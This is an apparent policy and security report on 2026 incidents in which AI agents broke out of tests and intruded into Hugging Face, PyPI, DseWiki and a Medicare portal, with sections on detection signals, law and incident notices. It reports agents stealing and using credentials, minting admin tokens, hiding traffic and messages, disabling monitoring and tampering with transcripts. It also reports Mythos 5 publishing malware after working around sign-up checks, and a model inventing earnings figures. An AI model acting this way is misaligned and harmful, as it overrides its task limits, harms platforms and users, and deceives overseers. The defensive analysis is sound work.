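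Signatures would have helped in some of the 2026 cases. If OpenAI had signed everything its agents sent to DseWiki, the moderator could have learned in May whose agents they were. Signatures would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because requests sent through other people's servers and accounts would have carried no OpenAI signature.

A valid signature proves only who operates the agent. An agent that exceeds its task can still produce valid signatures if its operator's software signs every request automatically. A signature could show a bank that a payment request came from Meta's assistant, but not that the customer had asked for the payment. Evidence of that has to come from the customer. The bank could ask customers to confirm each payment. It could also let them give the assistant its own token with a spending limit instead of their password.

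## Signals in credentials and uploaded files

A token with a spending limit lets a bank refuse a payment over that limit without knowing who or what is making it. Other checks on credentials and uploaded files share this advantage, but most give only weak evidence and few have published error rates.

### Leaked tokens

A platform can search public pages for leaked tokens before an agent finds them. A secret scanner finds text that looks like a provider's key, then makes a harmless request with it to check whether the key still works.

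Without that request, most alerts would be false. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) ran the open-source scanner TruffleHog on the landing pages of about 10 million websites. It flagged roughly 2 million possible credentials for 14 services, of which only 1,748 (0.09%) worked. Nearly all the false alarms came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, a string of 40 hexadecimal characters that also matches tracking IDs and file fingerprints. Telegram's keys have a much more distinctive format, and 85% of the matches worked. A platform can therefore make its own leaked tokens easier to find by giving them a distinctive format. Checking a key also requires help from the provider, and GitGuardian (2026) says about 46% of critical secrets have no official test.

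In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports that the company behind TruffleHog searched Hugging Face's public datasets and found 221,303 working credentials, including 787 Hugging Face tokens. Hugging Face (2024) had already announced that it would use the TruffleHog scanner on its own platform. When the scanner finds a working secret in a new public upload, Hugging Face emails the uploader. It cancels its own leaked tokens automatically only for organisations on its Enterprise plan.

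The uploader often isn't the token's owner. About 700 of the 787 tokens had first leaked elsewhere, and somebody had then copied them into a dataset with a lot of other text. Hugging Face issued these tokens, so it could cancel them and write to the owners. Cancelling them would break some people's programs, but anyone can use a working token in a public file. If Hugging Face had done this for every customer, the 14 tokens that an agent found in a public dataset in July might already have been useless.

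Most owners who don't cancel a leaked secret soon never cancel it. According to GitGuardian, 77% of the secrets it found in 2025 were still valid when it checked in 2026, as were 64% of those from 2022. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* reports that 70% of the 2022 secrets were still valid a year earlier. These are a vendor's figures, but they are consistent with Demir and colleagues' finding that keys had been on websites for an average of 12 months. After the researchers emailed the affected organisations, about half of the keys disappeared within two weeks.

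Deleting a key from a page doesn't cancel it, and other copies may exist. Ayrey found one key in 1,131 datasets.

### Fake keys and limited tokens

A canary credential is a fake key that a platform plants where an intruder might look. It gives no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. No customer has a reason to use it, so false alarms come mainly from researchers and scanners that test every key they find. A key planted on a public page could cause many false alarms.

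A canary works better in a place that only an intruder can reach. On 11 July, Hugging Face's server returned its own settings, including working credentials, to OpenAI's agents. A fake key stored with those credentials would have reached the agents too. OpenAI says that an agent tested a pair of recovered cloud-storage keys, apparently before any agent had run commands on Hugging Face's servers. If a fake key had set off an alarm at that point, staff might have had a chance to prevent most of the damage.

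A canary raises no alert if the intruder reads it but doesn't use it, which is how the model in GitGuardian's test treated the credentials it found. There are few measurements of how often canaries catch real intruders.

Limiting a token's permissions reduces the damage an intruder can do and also creates a signal of misuse. Of the 787 Hugging Face tokens in Ayrey's search, 237 could write to the platform, so an intruder could not have published anything with the other 550. In July, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a Hugging Face server and tried to list the rest of the cluster and read its secrets, but the system refused. A refused request from a valid credential deserves attention because programs rarely request access they were not meant to have, although a badly configured program may make the same forbidden request repeatedly.

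Short-lived credentials help against leaks that are found months later. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends Trusted Publishers, a system in which a developer registers the service that builds their software, such as GitHub. PyPI gives that service a token that expires soon after each release. A copy of the token in a dataset would be useless by the time anyone found it, but an agent that stole the token and used it within minutes would still succeed.

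Changing an account's password may not cancel its tokens. The service usually asks for the password when it issues a token and afterwards checks only the token, so old tokens keep working unless the service deletes them when the password changes. Whether tokens expire also depends on how the service has set them up. Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, an article by a security vendor, overgeneralises when it says that stolen tokens for connected apps survive password resets and don't expire, and it gives no measurements. But the possibility that stolen tokens still work is a good reason to replace tokens as well as passwords after a break-in.

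A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token because an intruder can use it to make new tokens. On 19 July, agents on OpenAI's systems found a signing key that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and they used it to make a new administrator token. Cancelling tokens one by one can't stop this. The owner has to replace the signing key.

### One token in many places, many tokens in one place

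An alert for any token used from a new network would flag a stolen token the first time a stranger used it, but it would also flag a developer on holiday or a script on a rented server.

A platform can also count the tokens used from each address. Companies and universities often send everyone's traffic through a few addresses, so a high count alone is weak evidence of misuse. A narrower rule would flag tokens that belong to unrelated people and appear at the same new address within an hour. This might have worked on 26 May, when OpenAI's agents used six exposed tokens to send write requests to Hugging Face. The agents reached the internet through a shared OpenAI system, so the requests probably came from only a few addresses.

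Agents can also hide their network address, as one did in July by using a stolen Hugging Face token through a public screenshot service. A login from a screenshot service is suspicious because the service has little reason to log in to anyone's account, but the platform would have to know that the address belonged to the service. Platforms rarely publish error rates for rules like these, presumably because the details would help attackers.

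### Scanning and opening uploads

A malware scanner compares uploads with known malicious files and looks for suspicious instructions, while a format scanner checks that a file is structured correctly. The dataset that made Hugging Face's server reveal its settings used HDF5, a scientific file format that lets one file point to data in another. A format scanner could have flagged a pointer that led outside the upload. It would also have flagged some uploads from researchers who had split their data across several files and got a path wrong.

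Scanners can't detect every malicious file, so platforms also open files on a machine that holds no secrets and can't reach the rest of the system. If a file searches for keys or contacts an outside address, the platform can record the attempt without harm. Some legitimate software downloads extra files during installation, so not every outside connection is a sign of malware.

PyPI, which publishes more about its results than most platforms, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) cites a count of 891 malware cases there in 2025, down from 1,575 the year before. If each case was a new project, about one in 300 new projects was malicious. A scanner that caught them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise two or three true alerts a day and seven or eight false ones, which a small team could check.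 Finding malware among new packages is therefore much easier than finding a few bad sessions among millions.

Malware is harder to detect when it arrives in a new version of a trusted package. In early 2026, attackers used an exposed token to publish malicious versions of two existing packages, LiteLLM and telnyx. PyPI received the first report about LiteLLM after 1 hour 19 minutes and quarantined the package a little over an hour later. By then it had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. For telnyx, PyPI's system acted automatically on reports from trusted researchers, but the total time was longer, at 3 hours 42 minutes.

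PyPI advises developers to set their software to ignore package releases less than about three days old. Both malicious releases would have been gone by then. But if everyone waited, some of the 13 people who reported the malicious LiteLLM release might never have come across it.

In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of its malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). These figures cover only reported malware, so they don't measure how much PyPI's scanners missed. Comparable figures for Hugging Face are hard to find.

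### The package that Mythos 5 published

Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was a new project, and PyPI removed it faster than either of those. The model was supposed to break into a fictional company in a hacking exercise. It found setup instructions telling the company's developers to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it decided to publish malware under that name and wait for the company's computer to install it. Because of the misconfiguration, the model could reach the real PyPI. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended publishing a malicious package to be a solution.

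The model had settled on its plan by action 69 of 1,881 and published at around action 1,400, so getting past PyPI's sign-up requirements took about 70% of the run. PyPI required an email address, and the model needed a phone number to get one. It looked for a free number, then tried to raise money for one through payment processors and cryptocurrency. At one point it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", but it soon rejected that conclusion. It finally found a disposable email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Anthropic could have stopped the run before the model published, but it wasn't monitoring the logs in real time.

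Mythos 5 published three versions of the package. Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the package's code belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The scanner whose credentials Mythos 5 stole evidently had access to working credentials while running untrusted code, which isolation is supposed to prevent.

PyPI removed the package within about an hour. The 15 scanners may have helped, since PyPI can automatically quarantine packages that trusted researchers report, but neither Anthropic nor PyPI has said so. Nobody seems to have connected the package with an AI developer at the time.

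The removal didn't stop the agent. It had assumed the scanners were scripted characters in the exercise and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Anthropic hasn't said when this happened (AI Incident Database, 2026). The security company Aikido thinks the package was probably anthropickit (Corgea, 2026). OSV's *Malicious code in anthropickit (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database, dates from 14 June and describes a package that collected private keys and passwords during installation and sent them to an outside address. If Aikido is right, Anthropic took about 40 days, until 24 July, to find the incident, but it hasn't confirmed the package's name.

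### The fake privacy filter on Hugging Face

A malicious repository on Hugging Face that spring, apparently the work of human criminals, was much better disguised. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how it copied the page of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release. The copy included instructions to run a script, loader.py, which printed fake training results while it fetched a hidden command from a public text-storage site. On Windows, this led to a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

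The program that carried out the theft was never on Hugging Face, so a scanner that compared the repository's files with known malware could easily have found nothing. The criminals could also change the command without editing the repository. A scanner that examined what loader.py did would have had more evidence. The script turned off a security check on its web connection, decoded a hidden address and ran whatever text it found there, a combination that is rare in legitimate programs. Running the script in isolation on Linux would have revealed the request to the text-storage site, but not the theft, because the next step worked only on Windows. The final program also checked for signs that it was running on a virtual machine, which analysts often use.

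The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the criminals almost certainly inflated these numbers, so the download count is not a reliable measure of how many people ran the script. The likes are more informative, because 657 of the 667 accounts that left them had names in one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Many real people choose names like that, but they rarely account for 98% of a project's likes.

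HiddenLayer reported the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from 24 April with a nearly identical script that used the same hidden address. Searching for the address would have connected the repositories immediately, but only after somebody had found one of them.

| Upload | What led to its removal | Time until removal | Known reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
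| Mythos 5's package | PyPI's security systems | About 1 hour | 15 systems, probably all scanners |
| LiteLLM | User reports | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 downloads |
| telnyx | Trusted researchers' reports and automatic quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes | Not published |
| Fake privacy filter | HiddenLayer's report | Not published | About 244,000 downloads, mostly or partly fake |

The quick removal of Mythos 5's upload is weak evidence that platforms can catch agents' uploads, because Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to conceal what it did. A criminal could tell an agent to hide the malicious part on another server, which would make its upload look much more like the fake privacy filter.

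### Encrypted parts, busy files and dormant accounts

Some uploads are suspicious even when the platform can't tell what is in them. Encrypted data looks random, which a scanner can measure as entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the file's bytes that have the value i. There are 256 possible values, so H reaches its maximum of 8 when all are equally common. Encrypted files score almost 8, while plain English text usually scores between 4 and 5. But compressed files and photographs also score close to 8, and a site for datasets hosts many of them.

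Compressed files and photographs normally begin with a few bytes that identify their format, but pieces of an encrypted file often don't. A better rule would flag several high-entropy files of similar size, with no recognisable format, that one account uploads within a few minutes. The encrypted archive that the agents uploaded in five parts in July would probably match. Some people's private backups would match too, and an agent could avoid the rule by adding another format's identifying bytes to the start of each file.

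A file that changes every few seconds may be carrying messages between programs. One change every five seconds produces 720 versions in an hour, far more than a person could write. Live data feeds and training logs also change quickly, so the platform would need to allow for known ones. A rule that counts only changes could also miss a channel like the one in July, because the compromised servers wrote to the dataset only when they started up or had results to report. Counting the machines that write to each dataset might have worked better.

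An account that publishes after years of silence may have a new user. The platform can compare the gap with the account's history with little effort. Many alerts based on this signal will be false, because volunteers do return to old projects, often to fix an urgent security flaw.

In July, PyPI stopped accepting new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). This prevents an intruder with a stolen token from adding malware to a release that people have trusted for years. PyPI says it knows of no case of this kind of attack (quoted in Willison, 2026). The intruder can still publish a new release, but users who have pinned their software to an older version won't install it.

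### Combining three weak signals

None of these upload signals would be much use alone on a large platform. Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads a day, of which 100 are unauthorised, and checks for the three signals in the table. The rates in the table are invented.

| Signal | Share of unauthorised uploads with the signal | Share of legitimate uploads with the signal | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
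| Token used from a new network | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Account silent for six months | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| File with high entropy and no known format | 50% | 2% | 25 |

An alert for every new network would catch 80 of the 100 unauthorised uploads a day, but would also flag about 50,000 legitimate ones. Suppose the platform instead raises an alert only when all three signals are present. If the signals are independent, it catches 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of the unauthorised uploads, or 20 a day. It also wrongly flags 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.002% of the legitimate ones, or about 20 a day, so about half the alerts are correct.

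Multiplying the ratios gives the same answer. Before any signal, the odds that an upload is unauthorised are 1 to 9,999. Each signal multiplies the odds by its ratio, and 16 × 25 × 25 = 10,000, so the three together bring the odds to about 1 to 1.

But the signals probably aren't independent. Somebody who returns after six months may well have a new computer or have moved house, and may be uploading an encrypted backup. Suppose the overall rates in the table stay the same, but half of legitimate uploads from silent accounts come from a new network, instead of 5%, and 10% of those contain an unreadable file, instead of 2%. The rule then wrongly flags 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1% of legitimate uploads, or about 1,000 a day. It still catches 20 unauthorised ones, so only 2% of the alerts are real.

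Signals can also overlap in unauthorised uploads, which helps the platform. If every upload an intruder made from a silent account also had the other two signals, the rule would catch 50 a day. The table shows the share of alerts that are real in each case.

| | Signals independent in legitimate uploads | Signals overlap in legitimate uploads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals independent in unauthorised uploads | 50% | 2% |
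| Signals overlap in unauthorised uploads | 71% | 5% |

Because nearly all of the platform's uploads are legitimate, it can estimate how often legitimate uploads have all three signals by counting last month's cases. At a million uploads a day, even the lowest rate above would produce about 600 examples a month. A site with 1,000 uploads a day would get one every 50 days, so it would have to test the rule for much longer.

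The platform could also replace the new-network signal with one that a returning owner is less likely to trigger, such as tokens from several unrelated accounts being used from one address. Suppose this occurs in 40% of unauthorised uploads and 0.1% of legitimate ones, whether or not the account has been silent. If 6% of legitimate uploads from silent accounts contain an unreadable file, the new rule raises about one false alarm a day. If the signals are independent in unauthorised uploads, the rule catches 10 of them a day, so about 90% of its alerts are real. But it misses the other 90, including all uploads by an agent that uses a single stolen token.

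## Who should catch it: platforms, developers and governments

The basic argument for giving developers primary responsibility for detection is that they may have a transcript in which the agent explains what it is doing, while even a well-designed platform detection rule will miss an agent that uses a single stolen token. But some agents belong to criminals, who won't report themselves, and this is the basic argument for giving platforms that responsibility instead. Many of those involved also say that the duty is shared, which is true but doesn't specify who has to do what.

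### Three positions

Officials mostly want developers to do more. Only developers hold the transcripts, know which agents are theirs and can stop all of them. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that his government and others had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. In July, after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, a European Commission official stressed "the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", as quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

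A developer that holds the transcripts may still not act. On 27 June, for example, OpenAI let a suspicious run continue. A developer's monitoring can also fail. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, points out that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

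At the Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon of OpenAI suggested that Australian organisations do more to safeguard their websites, because others might do on purpose what OpenAI's agent had done by accident, Information Age reports. Sandeep Shukla made a similar argument about India, where agents had used keys that organisations left in public. Kwon's advice was correct, because a page that runs a stranger's instructions will also run a criminal's. It was also convenient for OpenAI, whose agent had just broken into a government portal, but Kwon didn't offer it as an excuse and told the hearing that OpenAI's own response was not good enough.

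He also called for "a collective effort", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, similarly said in a July statement that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that defenders everywhere should have broad access to AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. His staff had just found that commercial models refused to help them analyse the attack.

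### Who could have known, and who could have stopped it

The table applies two tests to six of the year's cases. The last column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Case | Who could have known first | Who recognised it first | Who could have stopped it at least cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI, from its transcripts | Hugging Face | OpenAI, by monitoring the test |
| DseWiki | OpenAI, from its transcripts | The moderator | OpenAI, by closing the route that let agents write to the web |
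| Claude Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Anthropic, from its transcripts | PyPI | Anthropic, by checking that the exercise was offline |
| Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI, from its transcripts | OpenAI | Services Australia, by fixing the reporting page |
| Exposed keys in India | The developers, from their transcripts | The developers | The organisations, by cancelling the keys |
| PaperCut campaign | The victims or outside researchers | Unclear | The victims, by installing the fix |

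A developer could have known first in five of the six cases, the exception being the PaperCut campaign, which a criminal was running. But in three of those five, the platform or its moderator recognised the activity before the developer did, and in the other two, the affected organisation had an easier fix available than the developer did.

The last column makes platforms look better placed than they are. Fixing one page or cancelling one key is easy once you know which one, but an organisation has to find all its weak points because an agent needs only one. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations. Controlling how its own agents reach the internet would probably have taken less work in total than for each of those organisations to find the weakness the agents were going to use.

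Developers should have the main responsibility for catching their own agents. Platforms have to take the main responsibility for catching criminals' agents, and that work will also stop some developers' agents. A duty shared by developers and platforms is useful mainly when one side knows something the other needs. The moderator of DseWiki knew about the agents by 2 June but could not tell anyone who could stop them. OpenAI knew about the hole in the Medicare portal by 12 August but took four weeks to tell the people who could fix it.

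### The EU's duty to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making developers report such cases. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and in some cases to national authorities. The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025, according to Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*. The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

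The Act requires only that providers report without undue delay. OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that sets deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The reports go to the authorities, not to the public or the affected platform, so a developer could meet these deadlines without telling the platform.

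The Next Web argues that DseWiki doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, which seems right, since the main harm was the time a volunteer spent deleting pages. OpenAI reported it to the Commission anyway. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 7 September but didn't say when the report had arrived. The date would show whether the Commission learned of the incident through the reporting duty before the press did, in June or July, or whether the researchers' publication prompted the report on 5 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion and Anthropic's first three incidents before announcing them.

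The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* calls the Commission's response to DseWiki an investigation. Regnier described it more mildly, saying the Commission was examining the report and was in close contact with OpenAI.

The formal steps since then concern other incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests for information. She didn't name any companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into, and the office sent them because it found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).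 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic is whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission has not accused either company of breaking the law.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act therefore "very clearly" doesn't apply, and that it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the developer putting it into service. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered that the Commission won't enforce the rules during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

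The wording of the exemption, in Article 2(8), gives some support to each side. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. That definition doesn't fit an escape very well, because OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a closed environment. The exemption also covers only work done before a model reaches the market, so a developer testing a model its customers already use may not be able to rely on it.

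No court has decided the question, and the Commission's broad reading could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If Scannell is right, the duty to report would not cover most of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases above, which came from training or testing. The Act limits fines for providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 7% maximum mentioned in press reports applies to banned uses of AI.

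### Data-breach law and the California lawsuits

Data-breach laws are of limited use because they usually put the duty to report on whoever is responsible for the data. Under the EU's GDPR, for example, that organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell the regulator. When an agent breaks into a platform, the duty falls on the platform, which may not know about the break-in. The 53 cases in which agents uploaded ChatGPT users' images are different, because OpenAI was responsible for the images. It is debatable whether the images still counted as personal data after OpenAI had removed the names.

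Computer-misuse law targets whoever broke in. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under a California law that bans intentionally accessing computers and obtaining information from them without permission. The non-profit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says the same law would apply to other AI companies' incidents, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

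Intention is a difficulty because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but it is far from clear that a court would treat an agent's reasoning as its developer's intention. The argument may get stronger with each incident, since a company that knows what its agents tend to do has less excuse for letting them do it again.

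The group must also show that it is entitled to sue. It knows of no agent that has hacked it, but says the intrusion harmed it by forcing it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. Hugging Face, which has the obvious claim, indicated that it would not take legal action.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than OpenAI spends in ten hours on its review of old transcripts. A court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants orders that would make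 OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these matter far more than the penalties. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### The framework OpenAI published

On 5 September, the day after the DseWiki findings came out, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. OpenAI promised to write one, and on 16 September it published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

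Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate it and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs some technical review | 12 business days |
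| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve notifying third parties | None |

A published report explains what happened, any harm it did and how OpenAI discovered it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on the slowest track, which is for complex cases, "particularly those involving third parties", as Varghese writes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. That track has no deadline, even though it handles the cases in which a platform most needs to hear from OpenAI. The deadlines on the other two tracks are for telling the public, and some incidents, such as a model hiding a mistake from its own user, may not affect any platform.

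Even so, the targets are a big improvement on what OpenAI did before. It published six reports along with the framework, and the oldest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months earlier. One report described a model that looked for exposed API keys and used them without permission to search for a company's earnings, then made the figures up when it couldn't find them. Under an earlier version of its sorting, OpenAI would presumably have left that case for a system card, although a warning could have helped whoever owned the keys.

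A voluntary framework also depends on OpenAI finding the cases. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government and wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

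### What OpenAI told Australia and Singapore

At the Australian hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify an affected organisation "even if we don't fully understand the situation", as quoted by KBC. The Australian government is considering a law that would make developers report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI said it would welcome one. The government has also set up a taskforce on the breaches and is reviewing its own IT security and looking into whether the Medicare break-in was illegal.

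Nine days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told journalists in Singapore that the company contacts an organisation immediately once "we're confident that we've identified something". The two statements are compatible if OpenAI needs to be confident only that something happened, and can work out the details afterwards. But this standard allows long delays, because OpenAI could have said at any time during the four weeks it took to report the Medicare break-in that it was not yet confident.

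A deadline that starts when staff first record an incident would be harder to extend. Lehane didn't offer one, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. He has a point that some governments prefer a thorough analysis and others want to know at once, but a developer can satisfy both by sending a short notice first and a full analysis later.

### What a notice should contain

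A useful notice lets the recipient find the activity in its own logs and close whatever the agent used. Most of the items below are based on what went wrong or was missing in 2026.

| Item | Why the recipient needs it | Example from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end times in UTC | To find the right part of the logs | The Medicare break-in was on 18 June in California but 19 June in Australia |
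| Network addresses, including any relays | To find requests that didn't come directly from the developer | An agent used a token through a public screenshot service |
| Accounts and tokens | To cancel them and warn their owners | Agents used 14 Hugging Face users' tokens |
| Files read, changed or created | To work out what leaked and clean up | An agent left a test file on the Medicare server |
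| The weakness | To close it to everyone else | The Medicare reporting page ran a stranger's instructions |
| How and when the access stopped | To judge whether it could start again | OpenAI found one more running copy of a model six days after it had reported the whole family shut down |
| What the developer still doesn't know | To decide what to check independently | Some agents tampered with their own transcripts |

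The notice shouldn't contain working tokens, because a copy of the email could leak them again. The developer can instead send a hash of each token, which is a short code calculated from the token that can't practically be reversed. The platform hashes each token it has issued in the same way and looks for a match.

The first notice could be much shorter. For the Medicare portal, OpenAI needed to send only the time of the access, the address of the reporting page and a sentence about the flaw. If it had sent this on 12 August, and Services Australia had taken the same five and a half days to react, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August instead of 15 September. If the warning had been wrong, the agency would have lost some staff time.

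Even a platform that follows CERT-In's advice may delete its logs after 180 days, so a developer that finds an old incident should ask the platform to preserve its logs before starting its own long investigation.

### A contact channel that works in both directions

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer and Services Australia through an inbox that staff checked once a day. A better channel would need an address that someone monitors at weekends and a way to confirm that the sender is genuine. A recipient could easily mistake an unexpected email for a scam if it says an AI company has hacked them and asks them to look at the attached details. The developer could publish a phone number on its website for recipients to call and check.

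Whoever reports an incident also needs somebody else to contact when the affected organisation doesn't answer. One model is OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software. In certain circumstances, the policy allows OpenAI to report a flaw to a national incident-response team or to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent. Lehane has compared the rules he wants for AI incidents with those for software flaws. The comparison has limits, because an organisation that an agent has broken into needs to check for damage as well as install a fix.

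A channel should also let platforms ask developers questions. A platform that finds strange activity could send the time, the network address and something distinctive, such as a file name, and each developer could search its transcripts for those details. Searching for the name of a repository that the agents created would have returned far fewer transcripts of ordinary work than searching for Hugging Face's web address. If agent traffic were signed, the platform would know which developer to ask. Otherwise, a central body could pass the question to all of them.

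This might have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face had already cut off the agents when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. If Hugging Face had been able to send a question that day and OpenAI had recognised its own server's hostname, OpenAI would have had about three days to stop its agents before they read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud services on 19 July.

The channel would attract attackers because it would hold details of unfixed flaws. The central body could reduce this risk by storing only contact details and passing messages on in encrypted form.

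### Objections

For most organisations, more notices would add little to the false alarms that already overwhelm reviewers. OpenAI's review covers about 11 months of activity up to late September, and by then it had led to just over 100 organisations being notified, or around ten a month worldwide. Few of them would get a second notice. The load would fall on large platforms and national response teams, especially if developers reported every refused request. To limit this, developers could send an immediate notice when an agent got into a system, changed something, used somebody's credential or found an exploitable flaw, and put the rest in a monthly list.

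Transcripts contain private material, including users' data and developers' trade secrets, so developers have a reason to withhold them. But a notice needs to include only the requests the agent sent to the recipient and the responses it got, which passed through the recipient's systems anyway. The harder problem is that the recipient has to trust the developer's selection of those requests and responses. In important cases, outsiders can read transcripts at the developer's offices, as METR did. But METR's visits covered one incident, and a similar arrangement for 100 organisations would be slow and expensive.

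Legal exposure is the most serious objection. A developer that sends a notice admits that its agent acted without permission, and Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. A company that searches its transcripts carefully will find more to report than one that doesn't, and may face more lawsuits. The severe risks covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. Nothing in this year's record comes near that, so if the law made developers report only at that level, they would hardly ever have to report.

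A law could reduce the penalty for incidents that a developer reports promptly, while keeping the developer liable for damage and for incidents it conceals. Developers would then have less reason to hide incidents but would still have a reason to prevent them. Regulators would have difficulty telling a developer that searched and found nothing from one that didn't search, so the law would also need to require some searching. Regulators could test the searches by planting incidents and checking whether developers find them.

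Rules written for Hugging Face would be unreasonable for a wiki with two edits a year. DseWiki's moderator can't watch for alerts at night, and a legal duty to do so would probably force sites like it to close. It is reasonable to expect small sites to have a working contact address and to accept a daily edit limit if their host provides one. The developer should do the rest, including the cleanup. OpenAI's transcripts probably contain the names of most of the pages its agents created on DseWiki. With that list, the host could have deleted those pages in bulk before the moderator finished going through them alphabetically.
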